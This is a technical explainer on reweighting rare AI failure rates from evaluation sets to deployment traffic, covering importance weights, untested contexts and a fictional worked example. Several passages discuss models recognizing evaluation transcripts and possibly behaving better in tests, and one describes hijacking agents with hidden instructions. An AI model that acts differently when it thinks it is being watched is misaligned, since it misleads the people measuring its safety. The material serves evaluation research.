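# Reweighting rare AI failure rates to deployment traffic: unstable weights and untested contexts

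## What it means to reweight a rare failure rate

Before releasing an AI model, testers send it a set of requests, called the evaluation set, and count the failures, such as replies that help with a crime or give dangerous medical advice. The requests people send after release are the model's deployment traffic. The two sets almost never have the same mix of requests, so the failure rate in one is a poor guide to the failure rate in the other. Reweighting corrects for that difference. Testers sort both sets into contexts, which are categories of use such as medical advice or coding help, and count each test failure for more or less depending on how common its context is in deployment traffic.

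Survey statisticians have reweighted unrepresentative samples since the middle of the twentieth century. The arithmetic is simple, but rare failures can make the estimate unreliable. When a test of 100,000 cases finds a few dozen failures, one of them can carry enough weight to dominate the estimate. A context with no test cases adds nothing to the estimate, however often the model fails there.

### Why the test mix differs from traffic

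Safety testers oversample requests that are likely to go wrong because estimating a rare failure rate from random traffic takes much more grading. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests, and testers grade the replies to $n$ requests picked at random from traffic. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) gives the typical relative error of the resulting estimate as roughly $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$. Reducing that error to 10% takes $n \approx 100/\varepsilon$, or enough requests to produce about a hundred failures. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 requests, testers would have to grade a million replies.

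Developers oversample difficult and adversarial prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the industry's pre-release tests as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that testers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests its coding agent on 61 malicious prompts and 61 benign or dual-use ones (running network reconnaissance tools, for instance). It runs each prompt ten times, so half of the 1,220 tests are hostile. OpenAI takes many of its tests from real traffic, but these can be unrepresentative too. The main safety benchmark in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists of real conversations, but OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

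Failure rates on hard test prompts can differ enormously from those in production, and the size of the gap varies by subject. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared the two rates for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. The model gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of hard prompts about violence, while production had 13.7 such replies per 100,000 turns. For sexual content, the figures were 6.7% and 110.2 per 100,000. Unsafe replies about violence were therefore more than twice as common as those about sexual content in the test but eight times rarer in production, so no single conversion factor could turn one set of rates into the other. For extremism, the hard prompts produced no failures, while production had 4.6 per 100,000 turns. Part of the gap comes from the denominators, since the production figures divide by turns on every subject and the test figures divide only by prompts on the relevant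 subject. This is itself a difference in the mix of subjects, which a correction has to undo.

A raw test rate is useful for judging how a model copes with hard cases, but it is less reliable for predicting whether users will see more or fewer failures than before. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 instances in which a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the hard prompts had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them. Three of the six misses were in extremism, where the test rate was zero throughout. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids most of the mismatch by using the new model to regenerate the replies in recent real conversations. For the rarest failures, though, Williams and colleagues expect to need a skewed sample and to correct for the skew afterwards.

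### From context rates to a weighted rate

Write $p_i$ for the share of deployment traffic that falls in context $i$, and $r_i$ for the model's failure rate there. Every request belongs to exactly one context, so the overall failure rate in deployment is

$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i .$$

Testers do not know $r_i$ and have to estimate it. Let the evaluation set hold $N$ test cases, $n_i$ of them in context $i$, and let $f_i$ of those fail. The natural estimate of $r_i$ is $f_i/n_i$. Substituting it into the sum and rearranging gives

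$$\hat R = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{n_i/N}\,f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i f_i .$$

The importance weight of context $i$, $w_i = p_i/(n_i/N)$, is the context's share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the evaluation set. A context with a weight of 15 is fifteen times as common in traffic as in the tests. The weighted failure rate $\hat R$ is the sum of the weights of the failed test cases, divided by $N$.

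The weighted rate is right on average if the model fails as often in each context during testing as in deployment. If the test were repeated many times, context $i$ would yield $n_i r_i$ failures on average. Substituting this for $f_i$ cancels the $n_i$ and leaves $\sum_i p_i r_i$ over the tested contexts. Owen gives the general proof, under the name importance sampling. The rate from any one test can still be far off, and a developer usually has only one test.

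A second version divides by the sum of all the weights instead of by $N$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i n_i} .$$

This is the self-normalized rate. Its denominator includes the test cases that passed as well as those that failed. Since $w_i n_i = N p_i$, the denominator is $N$ times the share of traffic that the tests cover. If the tests cover all traffic, the two rates are identical. Owen uses the second form because it still works when one knows the weights only up to a common factor, which cancels.

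### A running example

The following numbers are fictional. A company has tested an assistant on 100,000 requests and wants to know how often it will fail in use. Users can also use an email agent, which reads and sends messages for them, but none of the test requests involved it.

| Context | Tests | Share of traffic | Weight | Failures | Failures per 100,000 tests in the context | Contribution to the weighted rate, per 100,000 |
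|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 20,000 | 60% | 3 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Coding help | 29,000 | 23.2% | 0.8 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| Hostile requests | 50,000 | 1% | 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Medical advice | 1,000 | 15% | 15 | 1 | 100 | 15 |
| Email agent | 0 | 0.8% | undefined | no tests | unknown | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100% | | 58 | 58 (raw rate) | 26 (weighted rate) |

The raw rate is 58 failures in 100,000 tests. For the weighted rate, the two failures in general chat count as 3 each, the five in coding as 0.8 each, the fifty hostile ones as 0.02 each, and the single medical failure counts as 15. The sum is 6 + 4 + 1 + 15 = 26, so the weighted rate is 26 per 100,000.

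Hostile requests produced 50 of the 58 failures but contribute only 1 to the weighted rate of 26 per 100,000, while the single medical advice failure contributes 15. The assistant failed at the same rate in both contexts, 100 per 100,000, so the difference comes entirely from how often users and testers sent each kind of request. If that one medical reply had passed, the weighted rate would be 11. The count of 58 failures therefore overstates how much evidence supports the estimate. A better measure is the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted test cases that would give about the same precision.

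Reweighting can also make a model look less safe. If the assistant had handled every hostile request correctly, the raw rate would fall to 8 per 100,000 but the weighted rate only to 25, so reweighting would about triple the estimate. A developer who trained a model heavily against hostile prompts and tested it mostly on hostile prompts could get a similar result.

The weights of all 100,000 test cases sum to 99,200, so the self-normalized rate is 26/99,200, or 26.2 per 100,000. The missing 800 correspond to the email agent's 0.8% of traffic. Quoting either 26 or 26.2 as the rate for all traffic requires an untested assumption about the email agent. Quoting 26 assumes that it never fails, while quoting 26.2 assumes that it fails about as often as everything else.

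### The two assumptions

The accuracy of the estimate of 26 depends on two assumptions. The first, equal rates, is that within each context the model fails as often in testing as in deployment. The second, called support or positivity, is that every context that occurs in deployment also occurs in the evaluation set.

A model's failure rate in tests can be lower or higher than its rate in real use. It may be lower because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it which came from evaluations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. It seems to have relied largely on obvious cues of format, such as exam-style questions, and recognizing a test when asked doesn't show that a model would act differently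 in one. Still, a model could use these cues. Attack tests, on the other hand, can overstate the failure rate. Anthropic measures how often an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, and its coding tests let the attacker train on the test scenarios and make 200 attempts at each. Real attackers typically have neither advantage, as Anthropic points out, so a failure rate from such a test is probably too high for the hostile requests that arrive in practice.

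Failure rates can also vary within a context, depending on how a request is worded. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword 309 harmful queries, without trying to make them deceptive, and estimated how the changes affected other models. When they asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 19%. That rewording is an extreme case because it was selected as the worst, but if wording alone can matter that much, testers and users can ask for the same thing under the same context label and see very different failure rates.

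Support fails in the example because the email agent was never tested. Owen states the condition separately for the two estimators. The weighted rate needs test cases wherever failures occur in deployment, while the self-normalized rate needs them wherever there is any traffic. The first condition is weaker, but that helps little in practice, since nobody knows beforehand that an untested email agent never fails.

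Rarity makes both assumptions harder to check. Checking whether the medical failure rate is the same in testing and in use requires a decent estimate of each, but the test produced only one failure. A single failure in 1,000 tests is about as likely if the true rate is 20 per 100,000 (a 16% chance) as if it is 300 per 100,000 (15%). Medical advice would contribute 3 per 100,000 to the overall rate in the first case and 45 in the second. For the rate in use, if it is 100 per 100,000, Owen's formula requires about 100,000 graded medical replies from real traffic to estimate it to within 10%. A company that had those would have little need for the reweighted figure for medical advice.

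Gaps in support, meaning deployment contexts that were never tested, matter more when failures are rare. If a model fails on 20% of requests, an untested 0.8% of traffic can shift the overall rate by less than one percentage point. If it fails on 26 in 100,000, that 0.8% could contain more failures than all the tested contexts together, without changing the test results.

### Weights on contexts and weights on outputs

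Angell and colleagues also use importance weights to study rare failures, but they weight a model's replies instead of the requests it receives. They treat the requests that reach a model and the replies it might give to each as two separate axes of safety testing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. To estimate the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed request, they sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling.

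These are output weights. They use the same algebra as context weights but are much easier to use in practice. Anyone who can run both versions of the model can calculate the probability of each reply exactly, and mixing some of the real model into the unsafe one is enough to guarantee support. Context weights, by contrast, depend on traffic shares, which somebody has to measure. Output weights don't account for traffic, because an estimate for one request contains no information about how many users send it. Testers can combine the two, using output weights to estimate the failure rate for requests within a context and context weights to add up the contexts.

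Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, apply weights to whole input texts. They defined eight artificial input distributions and estimated how often small models would produce a particular word fragment, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Random sampling with their budget of about 65,000 model calls would nearly always have returned zero. They instead searched for inputs that trigger the fragment and weighted each one by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the search. This did better than random sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest fragments the search often finds no triggering input, so the estimate is still zero, and that the method needs the exact probability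 of every input text.

Nobody can specify the probability that a real user will type a particular message, so testers sort messages into contexts and use each context's share of traffic instead. This is why they need the equal-rates assumption. If every message had its own weight, differences in wording within a context would not distort the estimate, but when a thousand different medical questions share a weight of 15, the estimate depends on testers having asked the same sort of medical questions as users do.

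## Describing contexts and computing their weights

The running example gave the contexts and traffic shares, but a real company has to choose the contexts and estimate how common each one is. It can then compute weights in three main ways: count requests in a table of contexts, train a classifier to tell test cases from traffic, or write a few features by hand and weight on those.

### Counting requests in a table

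The table method starts with a random sample of traffic. Human or automated labelers sort the sampled requests into the same contexts as the test cases, which gives the traffic shares needed for the weights.

Sampling noise in the shares is usually a minor problem. If the company labels 1,000 requests from traffic, its estimate of the 15% medical share will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points, and the weight of 15 will be off by about 1.1. Labeling mistakes can cause larger errors. Suppose one of the 50 failed hostile requests asked about poisons, and the labeler filed it under medical advice. That failure would count as about 15 instead of 0.02, and the weighted rate would rise from 26 to 41 per 100,000. Testers should use the same labeling procedure on both sets and check the labels of the failed cases by hand, which takes little time when there are only 58.

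Software reliability engineers call a table of usage shares an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It has no usage data, so it uses benchmark dataset sizes as stand-in shares and warns that such stand-ins do not suit real deployments. A company that did the same with its own evaluation set would give every test case a weight of 1 and get back the raw rate of 58 per 100,000.

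### Converting a classifier's odds into weights

A table gives every request in a context the same weight. To give each request its own, testers can train a classifier on the $N$ test cases and a sample of $M$ requests from traffic. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's probability that request $x$ came from traffic. Write $t(x)$ for how common the request is in traffic and $e(x)$ for how common it is in the evaluation set. By Bayes' theorem, a perfect classifier would give

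$$g(x) = \frac{M\,t(x)}{M\,t(x) + N\,e(x)} ,$$

and solving for the ratio gives the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{t(x)}{e(x)} = \frac{N}{M}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)} .$$

The last fraction is the classifier's odds, and $N/M$ corrects for the sizes of the two samples. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the weight this way. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, instead correct for sample size during training by giving the two samples equal total weight.

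Suppose the company samples 50,000 requests from traffic, of which 7,500 are for medical advice. The evaluation set has 1,000 medical cases, so a classifier given only the context would assign a medical request a probability of 7,500/8,500, or 0.88, of coming from traffic. The odds are 7.5, $N/M$ is 2, and the weight is 15, as in the table. Omitting the factor $N/M$ would halve every weight and give a weighted rate of 13 per 100,000, but it would not change the self-normalized rate.

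*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) scales the weights to average one. That would be slightly wrong in the running example, where the average is 0.992 because the tests leave out the email agent. It also recommends checking the weights for closure, which means applying them and seeing whether the reweighted sample matches the target. For example, if 4% of traffic is in French, about 4% of the reweighted test set should be too.

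Classifier weights are least reliable where the classifier is nearly certain. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the odds from 1 to 1.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99. Near-certainty is likely because test cases are easy to recognize. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from deployment. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would correctly judge which was more likely to be the evaluation 76% to 89% of the time, without training for the task. Rewriting prompts to make them more natural helps only somewhat. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a simple classifier rated 14.8% of benchmark prompts as deployment-like before such a rewrite and 26.4% after it.

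Some of the differences a classifier finds are unrelated to what users ask. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in scores for deployment transcripts came from which model had written the replies. The effect remained even when they regenerated the last nine messages of each conversation. The weights from a classifier trained on whole transcripts would therefore depend partly on which model wrote the replies, so training on the users' messages alone is safer.

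### Weighting on a few hand-written features

*MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) proposes computing weights from a few chosen properties of each input instead of the whole input. Users specify these properties by writing slicing functions, an idea borrowed from polling and epidemiology. Each slicing function is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". A slicing function is useful only if the property differs between the test set and deployment traffic and also affects the model's performance. If the property doesn't affect performance, weighting on it adds noise without making the estimate more accurate.

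Code the answers to the questions as $s_i(x) = \pm 1$. Mandoline then uses weights of the form

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \delta_i s_i(x) + \sum_{(i,j)} \delta_{ij}\, s_i(x)s_j(x)\Big),$$

where the second sum covers pairs of questions that the user considers related, and $Z$ makes the average weight one. The method chooses the $\delta$ values that bring the reweighted test set as close as possible to the target data. Users can also state how reliable each question is. The number of possible answer patterns is finite, so the weights cannot grow without limit.

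Mandoline fits the weights on half of the labeled data and estimates performance on the other half. When failures are rare, this leaves few of them for the estimate. In the running example, about 29 of the 58 failures would remain, with an even chance that the one medical failure would not be among them.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on tasks where they knew the true accuracy on the target data. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

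| Task | No weights | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying faces, with blurry photos rising from 1% to 30% | 1.7–2.0 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.16 |
| Detecting toxic comments, with a changed mix of groups mentioned | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, in new genres | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Hand-written features did best on the faces and the sentence pairs, but the classifier did best on the toxic comments. The features can be crude, since Mandoline's error on the toxic comments stayed at 0.10 points when keyword searches replaced human annotations.

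The result depends heavily on whether the user thinks of the right features. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues moved from ordinary sentence pairs to ones designed to trick models with overlapping words. With a single feature for word overlap, the estimate was off by 16.9 points, and more data would not have corrected it. Adding features for negation and word order cut the error to 11.8 points, adding sentence structure cut it to 6.9, and adding the model's uncertainty cut it to 5.9. Adding a classifier's prediction brought it down to 0.6.

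### Predicting coding scores from text alone

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BIS, a method for coding benchmarks that needs no hand-written features. BIS uses the language model BERT to turn each prompt into 768 numbers. It then fits one probability model to the prompts of an old benchmark with known scores and another to the prompts of a new benchmark. A prompt's weight is its probability under the new benchmark's model divided by its probability under the old benchmark's. BIS trims the largest tenth of the weights.

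Shi and colleagues used 1,140 tasks from one benchmark to predict the scores of four CodeLlama models on 992 tasks from another group of benchmarks, and vice versa. For a score that measures similarity to a reference solution, the errors averaged 1.1 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 1.9. For the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, which they measured for only one model, the errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

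These errors are small, but weighting may have done little to reduce them. Linear regression, one of the methods they compared, was off by an average of 1.7 points, and when the benchmarks swapped roles, its errors kept their size and changed sign (−3.4 and +3.4 points for one model). An unweighted average of the old scores would behave the same way, so BIS probably improved on no weighting by about 0.6 points. BIS is also fragile. Replacing its probability models with Gaussian mixtures raised the average error to around 30 points, and cutting the benchmarks to 100 prompts produced errors of up to 17 points. Shi and colleagues chose the trimming level after comparing the errors at several levels, which biases the reported errors downward. They did not test benchmarks from distant domains.

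*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) computes weights without modeling probabilities. It matches each target case to the most similar source case, then weights each source case in proportion to its number of matches. Every target case gets a match, however poor. A request to the email agent would therefore add weight to some coding or chat test, and the weights would not show that the agent was never tested.

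Neither Mandoline nor BIS provides evidence about rare failures. The smallest average error in either paper is 0.03 percentage points, or 30 per 100,000, which is larger than the weighted rate in the running example.

### How errors in the weights affect the rate

Let $w_j$ be the true weight of failed test case $j$ and $\hat w_j$ its estimate. Wrong weights change the weighted rate by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ \text{failed}} (\hat w_j - w_j) .$$

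Test cases that passed add nothing to the sum. If the medical weight is 20% too high, the rate rises from 26 to 29 per 100,000. The same relative error in the hostile weight raises the rate by only 0.2 per 100,000, even though it affects 50 failures.

A general measure of the weights' accuracy is therefore of little use when failures are rare, because the weights could be accurate overall and still badly wrong for the one medical failure. Hines and Miles give two upper limits on the error in a weighted estimate. The first is the average size of the weight errors over all test cases, so an average of 0.1 gives a limit of 10,000 per 100,000. The second is the root-mean-square weight error multiplied by the square root of the raw failure rate. For an error of 0.1 and a raw rate of 58 per 100,000, this limit is 240 per 100,000, or nine times the estimate.

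Hines and Miles also ran simulations with known true weights, estimating the average outcome if everyone received a treatment. They used 2,000 training cases and 20 background variables. The correct answer was 1, and nearly all the true weights were below 3. When they trained a neural network to predict who received treatment and inverted its probabilities, the estimate was typically off by 0.82. Training a similar network to estimate the weights directly, with a standard classification loss, cut the error to 0.04. They recommend losses that put less emphasis on large weights, because squared-error training tended to overfit them. Doubly robust estimators, which add a model of the outcome itself, offer further protection against errors in the weights.

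### Fine or coarse contexts

All of these methods require choosing how finely to describe requests. Within a narrow context, such as questions about the dose of one drug, the model plausibly fails equally often in testing and in use. But narrow contexts contain few test cases, so some of their weights become very large. Broad contexts keep the weights small but make equal failure rates less plausible.

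Suppose the company merges medical advice into general chat. The combined context has 21,000 tests, 75% of traffic and three failures, so its weight is 3.57. It contributes 10.7 failures per 100,000 to the estimated overall rate, which falls from 26 to 15.7. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the tests were repeated. It is the square root of the sum of the failed cases' squared weights, divided by $N$. Merging the contexts reduces it from about 16 to 6.4 per 100,000.

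The merged estimate looks steadier only because the medical failure now counts as 3.57 instead of 15. Medical advice makes up 20% of traffic in the merged context but less than 5% of its tests. If the true failure rates are those in the table, merging hides an under-tested context with a high failure rate and understates the overall rate by about 10 per 100,000 on average. The merged estimate would still tend to be closer to the truth, with a typical error of about 12 instead of 16. But the company would report a standard error of 6.4, about half the typical error, and would usually underestimate the risk.

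The test results can't show whether merging is justified. If medical advice and general chat had the same failure rate, there would still be a 14% chance that at least one of the three failures occurred in the 1,000 medical tests. The company has to decide whether to merge them based on what it knows about the model and the requests.

Splitting contexts further has the opposite effect. Suppose half of medical traffic is about drug doses, but only 100 of the 1,000 medical tests are. Dose questions would have a weight of 75 and other medical questions a weight of 8.3. The weighted rate would be 86 per 100,000 if the failed medical case was a dose question and 19 if it wasn't. The same 58 failures can give a weighted rate anywhere from 16 to 86 per 100,000, depending on how the company defines its contexts.

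With many features, small differences add up quickly. Take a numerical feature that follows a normal distribution in the tests and the same distribution shifted by $d$ standard deviations in traffic. Measured in standard deviations from its test average, a value $x$ has the weight $\exp(dx - d^2/2)$. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $\exp(d^2)$. The fraction of the sample that survives weighting, in the sense of effective sample size, is the square of the first divided by the second:

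$$\frac{1^2}{\exp(d^2)} = \exp(-d^2) .$$

For a shift of 0.5, 78% of the sample survives. For 40 independent features that each shift by 0.5, the surviving fraction is $\exp(-40 \times 0.25) = \exp(-10)$, or about 4.5 of 100,000 cases. Each shift looks small on its own, since a classifier using only one feature would be right 60% of the time, but a classifier using all 40 would be right 94% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the surviving fraction is about 5% for the best model in the study by Li and colleagues, which would rank 89% of pairs correctly.

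### Overlap when every conversation is unique

The problem isn't limited to normal distributions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied comparisons between treated and untreated people, which have the same structure as comparisons between traffic and tests. They asked how much two groups can differ if every weight lies between a lower limit $b_{\min}$ and an upper limit $b_{\max}$. For $p$ uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means can be at most

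$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-b_{\min})(b_{\max}-1)}{p}} .$$

If the weights lie between 1/15 and 15, the limit is 0.57 standard deviations for 40 features and 0.13 for 768, the number BIS uses. With 768 features, tests and traffic would have to be almost identical on most of them to keep the weights moderate. The limit is looser when the features are strongly correlated, for example because they all reflect a few underlying properties. Features taken from text are somewhat correlated, so these figures are too strict for them, but adding features that carry new information still tightens the limit.

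D'Amour and colleagues also relate the weights to how well a classifier can tell test cases from traffic requests. Suppose the best possible classifier is right 99% of the time on an equal mix of the two. Then at most a tenth of the mix can have weights between 1/9 and 9. The rest are either much rarer in traffic than in the tests, and contribute little to the estimate, or much rarer in the tests than in traffic, and carry very large weights.

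Text is an extreme case of this because almost every conversation is unique. If each conversation were its own context, equal failure rates would be a very safe assumption, but hardly any tested context would occur in traffic. The weighted rate would then be close to zero however often the model failed, so testers have to summarize conversations to get a meaningful estimate.

A summary of a context can leave out many of its details. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap is easier to achieve if a few properties account for all the systematic differences between the groups, or for everything that affects the outcome. Using only those properties means assuming that no others matter. For example, a summary might omit exam-style formatting because it seems irrelevant to whether medical advice is dangerous. This keeps the weights small, but the estimated failure rate will be too low if the model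 uses the formatting to recognize tests and behaves better in them.

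## Finding deployment contexts that were never tested

In the running example, the weighted rate would be 26 per 100,000 whether the email agent never failed or failed every time. The company knows about this gap because the agent has a row in its table. Other gaps are harder to notice, because a context may be missing from both the traffic sample and the tests, or may be grouped into a broader category.

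### What support requires

Support means that every context with traffic has at least one test case:

$$p_i > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; n_i > 0 .$$

A context that was tested but gets no traffic doesn't violate the condition. Suppose the testers had also written 5,000 prompts for a voice mode that the company never launched. Voice mode would have a weight of zero, so its failures would drop out of the weighted rate, and the only wasted effort would be the grading. A context with traffic but no tests can't be reweighted, because its weight would be $p_i$ divided by zero.

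The same condition applies in medicine. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar (2025), in *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, compare patients in a drug trial that has no control group with patients from outside it. To estimate how the drug would work in the outside patients, they need every type of outside patient to occur in the trial, but the trial can include other types too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that estimating a treatment's average effect on everyone requires overlap in both directions, meaning each type of person must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. A reweighted failure rate concerns only deployment traffic, so every deployment context must occur in the tests, but the tests can include other contexts too.

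Without support, test results can't determine the overall rate. Let $u$ be the untested share, and take two systems that have the same failure rate $r_i$ in every tested context. In the untested contexts, system A never fails and system B always fails. Any given test result is equally likely for both, but their overall rates differ by

$$R_B - R_A = \sum_{i:\,n_i>0} p_i\,(r_i - r_i) + \sum_{i:\,n_i=0} p_i\,(1-0) = u .$$

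In the running example $u$ is 0.8%, or 800 per 100,000, which is about thirty times the weighted rate.

In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) state the general result that a probability defined only on the source has an arbitrary average over the target if the target population extends beyond the source's support. An earlier version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), splits the average into a covered and an uncovered part, much like the sum above. There they also note that several fields rule this problem out by assumption, which is called positivity in causal inference, absolute continuity in measure theory and support overlap in importance sampling.

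### Structural gaps and chance gaps

A context can be missing from the tests because the testing plan could never have produced it, or because the plan could have produced it but by chance didn't. Liu and colleagues call these structural and random violations of positivity. In drug trials, according to Campbell and Remiro-Azócar, structural gaps come from entry rules that exclude some types of patient, while random gaps are mainly a problem in small samples. For an AI system, a tool leaves a structural gap if the company launched it after writing the tests or if the testing software can't run it.

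The expected number of test cases usually shows whether a context is missing by chance or because the test plan left it out. Suppose the company had drawn its 100,000 tests at random from a pool in which 0.8% of requests used the email agent. It would have expected 800 such tests, and the chance of getting none would be practically zero, so the plan must have left the agent out. A context that makes up 1 in 100,000 requests in the pool would be missing by chance 37% of the time.

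Running more tests under the same plan will eventually fill a chance gap but never a structural one. Chance gaps also distort the average less. If testers calculate weights from the planned mix of tests instead of the actual counts, the weighted rate is right on average over many rounds of testing, because rounds that include a rare context offset those that miss it. The rate from any single round can still be far off.

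Structural gaps occur even when testers start from real traffic. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also had to leave out temporary chats, enterprise customers, API requests and conversations with attached files. They say their production rates best represent this filtered traffic. They also list changes that could make future traffic differ from past traffic, including new applications, third-party tools, world events, privacy changes and seasonal use. An evaluation set that covers every deployment context when testers finish it can therefore have gaps a month later.

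### Checking for gaps

The first check is to compare the traffic and test counts for each context, using the labeled traffic sample that supplied the shares. Any context with traffic but no tests is a gap. A sample of 1,000 requests would contain about eight for the email agent, and only about one such sample in 3,000 would contain none. A context with 0.1% of traffic would be missing from 37% of samples that size.

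This check finds an untested context only if the categories separate it from the tested ones. If labelers could choose only from the contexts in the evaluation set, they would probably file email requests under general chat. General chat would then have 60.8% of traffic and a weight of 3.04, and the table would no longer show the gap. Labelers therefore need an "other" category, and somebody has to read what ends up in it. Combinations of features can also go untested. The tests might include general chat in French and medical advice in English, but no medical advice in French. Splitting the table by language and tool would reveal this, but five contexts, ten languages and three tools make 150 cells, and a sample of 1,000 would leave many of them empty.

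The sum of the weights is a quick check on the arithmetic, since it equals $N(1-u)$ and falls below $N$ whenever there is a gap. In the running example, the sum is 99,200, which reflects the missing 0.8%. If email requests were filed under general chat, the sum would be exactly 100,000, so this check can't find a gap hidden inside a broader category. It is also less precise when the weights don't come from actual test counts. If testers had drawn the cases at random and based the weights on the planned mix, the sum would typically vary by about 570 from one draw to the next, so a shortfall of 800 could easily be chance.

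A classifier trained to tell test cases from traffic can find gaps that nobody thought to include in the table. Testers should measure its performance on held-out examples, because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples. If it separates the two sets almost perfectly, hardly any traffic resembles the tests. A moderate score doesn't rule out a small gap, though. In the running example, a classifier given only the context of each request would distinguish a random traffic request from a random test case 84% of the time. If the email agent were removed from traffic, the figure would still be 84%.

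It is more useful to look at the individual requests to which the classifier assigns a probability near 1 of coming from traffic. In a sample of 50,000 traffic requests, the 400 or so for the email agent would get a probability close to 1, compared with 0.88 for medical advice. Someone then has to read the high-probability requests and decide whether the features that distinguish them could affect failures. Retraining the classifier without a suspicious feature, such as formatting, shows how much of the separation depends on that feature, but not whether the feature changes the model's behavior.

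Testers can also convert every request into a numerical vector and measure how far each traffic request is from the nearest test case. They should first read the requests that are farthest away. Distances between neighboring test cases give a rough idea of what counts as far. The vector should include which tools the request can use, because text alone can be misleading. For example, "summarize my landlord's message" might look much like an ordinary chat request, even though the assistant has to open the user's mailbox to answer it.

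Testing a nearby case doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way in deployment. Chen and Xia derive an error bound that holds even when the test and deployment distributions have different supports, but it assumes that the model's output and the loss change only gradually with distance. A language model's output can change much more abruptly, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

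### Contexts missing from the traffic sample

All of these checks rely on a traffic sample that will miss some contexts. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the share of traffic that falls in the missed contexts. If $M_1$ contexts appear exactly once in a sample of $M$ requests, the Good–Turing estimate of that share is $M_1/M$.

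To see why, take a context with traffic share $p_i$. It appears exactly once with probability $M p_i(1-p_i)^{M-1}$ and not at all with probability $(1-p_i)^M$. On average, therefore,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[M_1]}{M} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{M-1} \approx \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{M} ,$$

and the sum on the right is the average share of traffic in the missed contexts.

With the five broad contexts of the running example, a sample of 1,000 requests would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, because even the email agent would appear about eight times. Suppose the company instead sorts the 1,000 requests by specific task, and 12 tasks appear only once. It would then estimate that 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of traffic falls in tasks the sample missed. The typical error of this estimate is about $\sqrt{M_1 + 2M_2}/M$, where $M_2$ is the number of contexts that appear exactly twice. With five such contexts, the error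 would be about 0.5 percentage points.

The evaluation set may include some of the tasks that the sample missed. If email requests are still the only ones in the sample without matching tests, the untested share ranges from about 0.8%, when the tests cover all the missed tasks, to about 2%, when they cover none. Inconsistent labels would make the estimate too high, because a labeler who gives a familiar task a new name creates a context that appears only once. The formula also assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample, so it can't account for a tool that the company launches next month.

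### How self-normalizing hides a gap

With $N(1-u)$ instead of $N$ as its denominator, the self-normalized rate is

$$\tilde R = \frac{1}{1-u}\sum_{i:\,n_i>0} p_i\,\frac{f_i}{n_i} .$$

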